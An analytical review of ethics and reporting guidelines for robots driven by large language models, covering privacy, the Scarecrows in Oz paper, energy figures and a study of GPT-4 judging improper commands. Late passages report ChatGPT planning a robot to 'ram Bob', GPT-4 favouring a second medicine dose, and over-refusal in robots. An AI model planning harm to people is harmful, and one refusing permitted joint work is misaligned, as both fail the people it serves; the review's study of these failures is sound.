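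These robots are old, and the specific faults may not apply to current models. The questions that Denning and colleagues wrote for designers have aged better. Nine of the 14 are about the robot and its surroundings:

- What is it for?
- How mobile is it?
- What can it move or manipulate?
- What can it sense?
- How does it communicate with other devices?
- Who will use it?
- Where will it operate?
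- Which other people and animals will be around?
- Did its developers take security and privacy into account?

The other five questions are about harm. Designers should ask whether the robot creates or worsens risks to privacy, property, physical safety or emotional well-being, and whether somebody could combine it with other robots to cause harm. The question about other people matters because a home may contain guests, small children and people with disabilities who didn't choose the robot. Someone who is deaf, for example, may not hear a warning chime.

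In the 2009 study, the danger was an outsider taking over a robot. In the 2023 column, a robot can also violate privacy while working as designed, by overhearing a conversation, storing it and repeating it to someone else. The authors consider this risk especially high if the robot doesn't keep track of where it learned something. They don't cite the 2009 study or any other research in this part of the column.

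Phones and smart speakers already listen to people at home, and a smart speaker that reads out messages can reveal private information to the wrong person. A robot's body can even help privacy. All three of the 2009 robots made noticeable noise when they moved, so while moving they were harder to overlook than a microphone on a shelf. Still, a robot that can follow people from room to room and chat about what it has heard seems worse than these devices, though the difference is one of degree.

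### What the authors tell designers to do

The column mostly advises restraint. Designers should limit a robot's conversations to topics it can handle responsibly, and the robot should admit ignorance about the rest. Not every robot needs to make small talk, since social conversation carries more ethical risk than talk about a task. The column also advises against using LLMs to generate a robot's speech.

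Before speaking, a robot should check whether listeners might infer anything private from its words. Its appearance and behavior should make its real abilities obvious, and it should tell people how certain it is. Users should know what data the robot collects, where the data goes, how long it stays there, who can see it and how to remove it. They might also get "privacy knobs", settings that control what the robot records and with whom it shares that information. For some privacy-sensitive settings, the authors suggest that developers consider not using such robots at all.

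Limiting what a robot talks about is probably more reliable than explaining its abilities, because it doesn't depend on how users react. The people in the staged fire followed a robot they had been warned about. In the medication study, 63 percent followed the robot when it explained its records and 73 percent when it didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The same study gives only weak support for avoiding small talk. A friendly robot with a good memory for past conversations persuaded 74 percent, compared with 62 percent for a curt one, but this difference wasn't significant either. Small talk may also be the whole purpose of a companion robot.

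Two pieces of the advice conflict. A robot that answers a sexist remark by saying it isn't programmed to discuss the subject gives the kind of weak response the authors warn about. Even a robot with a narrow range of topics therefore needs a direct reply ready for such remarks.

### Privacy or recognition

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that another pair of needs may conflict. People may want a robot to recognize them individually without extra hardware, but they may also want it to protect their privacy. Williams and colleagues note that different communities may rank these needs differently, but they don't work through a case.

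Suppose a robot manages medicines for a grandmother, her daughter and her son-in-law, and the grandmother asks when to take her pills. If the robot can't tell who is speaking, it must either read her schedule to anyone who asks, including a visitor, or refuse everyone. To recognize her voice, it has to store a sample of it and compare other voices in the room, including the visitor's, with that sample. A wristband that identified her would avoid this, but she might forget to wear it, and anyone who picked it up could ask questions in her name.

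Recognition therefore gives her more privacy from other people in the house but less from whoever can access the robot's data. Explanations involve a similar trade-off. In the medication study, the robot that explained itself traced the new schedule to an iPad on the family's shared account. With that explanation, 35 percent of viewers thought another person had changed the information, compared with 5 percent without it. In a real family, such an explanation could expose an innocent mistake or alert someone whose partner was tampering with the schedule.

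A reasonable default might be to store voice samples only from people who agree, delete all others immediately, and offer a wristband to anyone who refuses. The authors suggest leaving the choice to each community, but people in the same home may still disagree. A grandmother may want the robot to know her voice, while a visiting nurse may not want it to listen at all.

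## What developers owe others when they put language models in robots

In their 2023 column, Williams, Matuszek and their co-authors opposed LLM-generated robot speech because the models were often fluent without being accurate or appropriate. By January 2026, Matuszek was first author of a set of guidelines for researchers who put LLMs in robots. A paper written between the column and the guidelines explains most of the change.

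### Scarecrows

In *Scarecrows in Oz* (2023; journal issue dated 2024), Williams, Matuszek and colleagues accept LLMs as stopgaps, by analogy with the Wizard of Oz method. In that method, a researcher who studies a robot's gaze can have a hidden person type out what participants say instead of spending a year on speech recognition. Nobody would sell such a robot, but the study can go ahead. An LLM can fill the same kind of gap. The paper calls an LLM in this role a Scarecrow, after the character in the novel who has no brain.

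Their main example is DIARC, a software architecture behind many papers in the field. Newcomers to DIARC have to write grammar rules that turn sentences into logical expressions, even if their own project is about emotion or moral reasoning. A short prompt to ChatGPT did the same job on the paper's test sentences. Matuszek and her co-authors would count an LLM as ordinary engineering, not a Scarecrow, if it were the best parser available and met the researcher's needs.

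The risk depends on which gap in the robot's system the LLM fills. A model that replies freely to whatever a user says could produce hate speech, while one that only turns instructions into logical formulas has little chance to. Matuszek and her coauthors therefore want researchers to report where they used an LLM and why, what the ethical risks are, and whether they plan to replace it.

This mostly narrows the column's position rather than reversing it. The paper grew out of the April 2023 workshop on dialogue with robots, so Williams and Matuszek held both views in the same year, and it still contains a warning that putting ChatGPT directly on a robot "may be a recipe for disaster". The one mild exception is their second DIARC example, which uses ChatGPT to turn a logical expression into a sentence for the robot to say. The column ruled out this kind of language generation, although here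 ChatGPT only words content that the robot has already selected. The 2026 guidelines go further. They don't repeat the ban, and they advise developers to let users know when an LLM helps to generate an interaction.

"Scarecrows in Oz" said in 2023 that LLMs regularly produced plainly false text and that the problem was "not clearly solvable". This objection is now partly outdated, because current models are far more accurate than ChatGPT and its contemporaries were then. The paper's other objections don't depend on accuracy: outsiders can't inspect a commercial model, its behavior may change between versions, and a robot that imitates typical internet text will sound like the people who wrote most of it.

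In *Stop Pretending Social Robots Are Inevitable*, Thill (2026) gives the idea qualified praise. In the original Wizard of Oz method, developers gradually replaced the hidden person with code until the person was no longer needed. Thill thinks robot researchers have largely forgotten this and credits the Scarecrow paper as an exception, but complains that the field is rediscovering a 1980s method "apparently without even realising". The complaint is a little unfair to Williams and colleagues, who cite John Kelley's 1984 article on the method.

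A more serious worry is that nobody will replace the Scarecrows. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) describes a robot project that began using LLMs in late 2022 to match free-form speech to fixed command templates. For reasoning, the developers later combined an LLM with Prolog, a logic programming language, and then let the LLM reason directly, so the stopgap took over from the principled module. As models improve, researchers have less reason to build principled replacements, though one project doesn't establish a trend.

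### Five groups and six questions

The guidelines came out of a half-day workshop, also called *Scarecrows in Oz*, at the field's main conference on March 11, 2024. After the talks, the more than 30 attendees split into groups for an hour and filled in worksheets on who needs to know about a robot's LLM, what they need to know, and why. The organizers merged the worksheets into one table. Matuszek, Williams and colleagues (2026) expanded it in *Reporting Guidelines for Large Language Models in Human–Robot Interaction*, using earlier research on reporting.

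| Group | What they need to know | How to tell them |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Robot architecture, model, data, exact prompts, dates of queries, ethical risks | Papers, applications to ethics boards |
| Engineers | What the model depends on, its inputs and outputs, how it fails | Technical reports, short "model cards" |
| End users | When an LLM is involved, how it can go wrong, who keeps their data, how to opt out | Quick-start guides, the robot's own speech, public education |
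| Decision makers, such as hospital managers and parents | The same, plus long-term costs and risks to people who have no say | Specification sheets, formal training |
| Lawyers and regulators | Where training data came from, what happens to users' data, how companies treat data workers | Policy briefs, public documents |

Separating end users from decision makers is useful because a nurse may have no choice about working with a robot that delivers medicine, and patients will ask the nurse about it, not the manager who bought it. But the workshop invited academics and people from industry, so its account of what a nurse or a regulator needs is largely an informed guess by people who build and study robots.

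Matuszek and colleagues reduce the advice for researchers to six questions that every paper should answer:

1. Which model did you use, and which version?
2. Why did you use an LLM, and why that one?
3. How did you evaluate it, on its own or only as part of the whole system?
4. Is it a Scarecrow, or do you recommend it for real use?
5. What does it do in the robot, and how does it connect to the rest?
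6. What ethical problems come from using an LLM at all, and from using it in this way?

The fourth question is the most valuable, because people can easily mistake a working laboratory demonstration for a product. Elsewhere, the article recommends reporting prompts, query dates and training data, but the list doesn't explicitly include them. None of the papers reviewed in the article mentioned where a model's training data came from, so it's odd to leave that off the minimum list. Researchers often couldn't provide this information, though, because OpenAI and Google don't disclose exactly what they train on.

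### The third hand

To show what good answers look like, the authors wrote a report on an imaginary study. In the study, a person assembles a slot-together toy while a robot acts as a "third hand". The person might say, "Okay, now hand me the red part." The system sends OpenAI's GPT-4o a transcript of the request, an image of the workspace, and lists of five toy parts and 14 permitted actions, such as "move left" and "open hand". The model picks from these lists.

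The sample gives the model version, the prompt and the five days in December 2024 when the queries ran. Its imaginary researchers chose the model because it was accessible and did well in a Wizard of Oz pilot. They point the camera so that it shows only hands and arms, and they plan to switch to a smaller local model later. They admit they never evaluated the model separately from the robot, so a reader couldn't tell which of the two caused a failure.

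Transcribing speech, one of the safeguards, may backfire. According to the sample, it may reduce the effect of a speaker's accent, but in the lab's own 2021 study, transcripts put accented speakers at a disadvantage.

The energy figure is wrong by a wide margin. The sample has 20 participants who give an average of 16.3 instructions each, at 0.047 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per query:

20 × 16.3 × 0.047 kWh ≈ 15.3 kWh

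The multiplication is right, but the last number is wrong. It comes from *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023), which reports 0.047 kWh per *thousand* queries. With that correction, the total is 15.3 watt-hours (Wh), less than the 22 Wh the paper gives for one smartphone charge. Another sample in the guidelines puts a GPT-4 query at 0.3 kWh. This looks like the same kind of mistake, because a well-known 2025 estimate for a ChatGPT query was about 0.3 Wh.

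The corrected figure is probably too low for GPT-4o, since Luccioni and colleagues measured open models that wrote only ten tokens, or word pieces, at a time. Better numbers now exist. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Google reported 0.24 Wh for the median Gemini text prompt. Bahi's *TokWatt* (2026) compared 134 published estimates and estimated 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer, with a range of 0.16 to 0.99 Wh.

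| Source of the figure | Energy per query | Total for 326 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, GPT-4 sample | 300 Wh | 98 kWh |
| Guidelines, "third hand" sample | 47 Wh | 15.3 kWh |
| Luccioni and colleagues, as measured | 0.047 Wh | 0.015 kWh |
| Google, median Gemini prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.08 kWh |
| Bahi, short chat answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.11 kWh |

The robot's queries include images, which could raise the total. But even at 2.9 Wh, Bahi's value for a chat about a long document, the study would use less than 1 kWh. The mistake matters because the samples are meant to be copied, and one of them concludes from the 0.3 kWh figure that such models may be unsuitable for robots that interact often. At 0.34 Wh, a thousand exchanges a day would use about a third of a kilowatt-hour. In one way the error supports the authors' case for disclosure, since readers can find it only because the sample shows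 its arithmetic and source.

### GPT-4 as a judge of commands

Matuszek's lab has also tested an LLM in one of the riskiest roles, deciding when a robot should refuse a command. In *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024) wrote eight short scenarios in which somebody gives a robot an improper command. For example, a student asks a robot supervising an exam for an answer, a pharmacist asks for medicine the robot has already dispensed to the patient, and a friend wants to order carrot cake for someone who hates it.

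GPT-4 ranked five ready-made replies to each command. One agreed, one refused without a reason, and three refused with a reason based on the robot's role, the situation, or both. GPT-4 ranked agreement last in seven of the eight scenarios and fourth in the remaining one. The researchers then gave each of 100 online participants one scenario and asked what the robot should do.

Of the participants, 81 thought the robot should refuse, and 80 rated GPT-4's preferred reply appropriate or highly appropriate. Only 36 chose the same kind of reason as GPT-4 did. There were three kinds to choose from, so random guessing would match about a third of the time. People whose view on refusing matched GPT-4's rated the reply 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.37 for those whose view didn't. Whether they chose the same kind of reason made no clear difference to their ratings.

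Wen and colleagues conclude that an LLM may be a reasonable "first line of defense" for spotting improper commands. They advise against relying on one to explain a refusal or to reason about why something is wrong, and against presenting it as an authority. They suspect that people may have accepted GPT-4's reasons because robots are persuasive. People might also accept any relevant reason, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations.

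All eight commands were improper, so a model that refused everything would have passed, which weakens the case for a first line of defense. Refusing too much is also a fault in a robot. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), on a safety benchmark for humanoids controlled by LLMs, uses the term "overcompliance" for caution so excessive that it disrupts joint work. The pharmacy scenario is also worrying, because GPT-4 ranked handing out a second dose above a refusal. The refusal, which it ranked last, gave the silly reason that a good teammate doesn't help dispense medicine.

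The study used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and the closest tests of newer models cover slightly different questions. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) summarizes a comparison of GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude with people on ethical dilemmas. The results suggest that something like Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids harming people or letting them come to harm, may guide the models' choices. That is consistent with GPT-4's refusals, but a model that answers dilemmas well may still carry out a bad command.

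In a "No Worries" project demonstration without a robot, somebody asked ChatGPT for a behavior tree, a structured plan for a robot, to "ram Bob". It produced a plausible sequence for approaching Bob and driving into him. GPT-4 rejected milder requests when the researchers asked it to judge them, so a model may not judge a request when its task is to plan. On the project's real robots, the LLM interpreted requests while developer-approved code controlled the actions. The third hand's list of 14 actions sets a similar limit. Such limits seem safer than trusting the model to refuse.

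Discrimination is harder to block with a list of actions, because every action may be harmless and the unfairness lies in who gets help. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) describes a test for this. In one scenario, an animal-shaped companion robot lives with several generations of a family, and the model must choose whether to comfort a younger or an older person when both are in distress. In other scenarios, it must choose between many people and few, or between people of higher and lower status. The forced choice shows the model's preference, though a real robot could often help both people in turn.

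Such results are difficult to combine into an overall failure rate. Wang and Xu (2026) reviewed 86 studies of LLMs in human-robot interaction and found them largely exploratory, with widely varying methods and measures. This is a good reason for common reporting rules.

### What disclosure can't do

Matuszek and colleagues concede that disclosure has limits. Technical information may be too hard to understand or too long to absorb, and companies can use it for "transparency-washing", publishing documents mainly to shift responsibility onto users. They recommend following research on digital consent and not burying risks in license agreements. That would improve the documents, but a nurse who fully understands the risks still can't switch the robot off, so limits on what the robot may do help people without a choice more than information about it does.

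The guidelines also leave out bystanders, such as people near a museum robot. A footnote acknowledges that bystanders may have privacy concerns but puts them outside the article's scope. This is a step back from the 2009 household robot study, which included bystanders.

Matuszek and colleagues' most contentious claim is that safety training will probably reinforce "White supremacist and patriarchal" expectations of behavior. In a common method, human raters compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward those they prefer, so Matuszek and colleagues infer that the model absorbs the raters' biases. That inference is plausible, but the conclusion about which expectations the model will reinforce needs evidence about who the raters were, what instructions they had and what they rewarded, and it is supported by a single citation. Their own GPT-4 sample includes a reference to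 OpenAI's reliance on Kenyan workers for its safety measures, which makes it less obvious whose biases the model would absorb. Researchers could test the claim by giving the same robot scenarios to a model before and after safety training, varying only the race and gender of the people involved.

### Licenses, schools and uptake

Workshop participants also proposed licensing, either as a voluntary certificate in the uses and risks of LLM-driven robots or as a professional license that employers and the law would expect. A license would make it easier to hold someone accountable, but the authors warn that the time and effort required would burden individuals and small businesses most. Starting with the voluntary certificate seems sensible because the field hasn't yet agreed on what a license holder should know.

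They also call for public education, since a warning label means little to someone who doesn't know what an LLM is. They want roboticists to help teachers develop lessons, and they cite existing efforts such as AI4K12, which deals with AI in schools. There is little public record of Matuszek's own ethics teaching. Her UMBC profile page lists only one course, on human-robot interaction, from spring 2016.

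Few people seem to have taken up the guidelines so far. On February 27, 2026, five weeks after publication, the publisher's page showed 354 downloads and no citations, but it is too early for those figures to mean much. A better indicator is the policy of the conference that hosted the workshop. HRI 2027's *Guidelines for Authors* require researchers to describe in their methods section any generative AI they used in the research, which overlaps with the questions about which model a researcher used and what it did. But the organizers add nothing to the general policy of the ACM, their publisher, and they don't mention the six questions or require a discussion of ethical risks.

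Other researchers have reached similar ideas separately. *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?* (Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) presents a web form for reporting studies, built because the field had no standard. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) appeared in Nature Human Behaviour. *Guidelines for Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI* (Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo) offers eight rules for research on human-computer interaction, based on a study of 18 authors and reviewers. Unlike these, the list by Matuszek and colleagues is written specifically for LLMs in robots.
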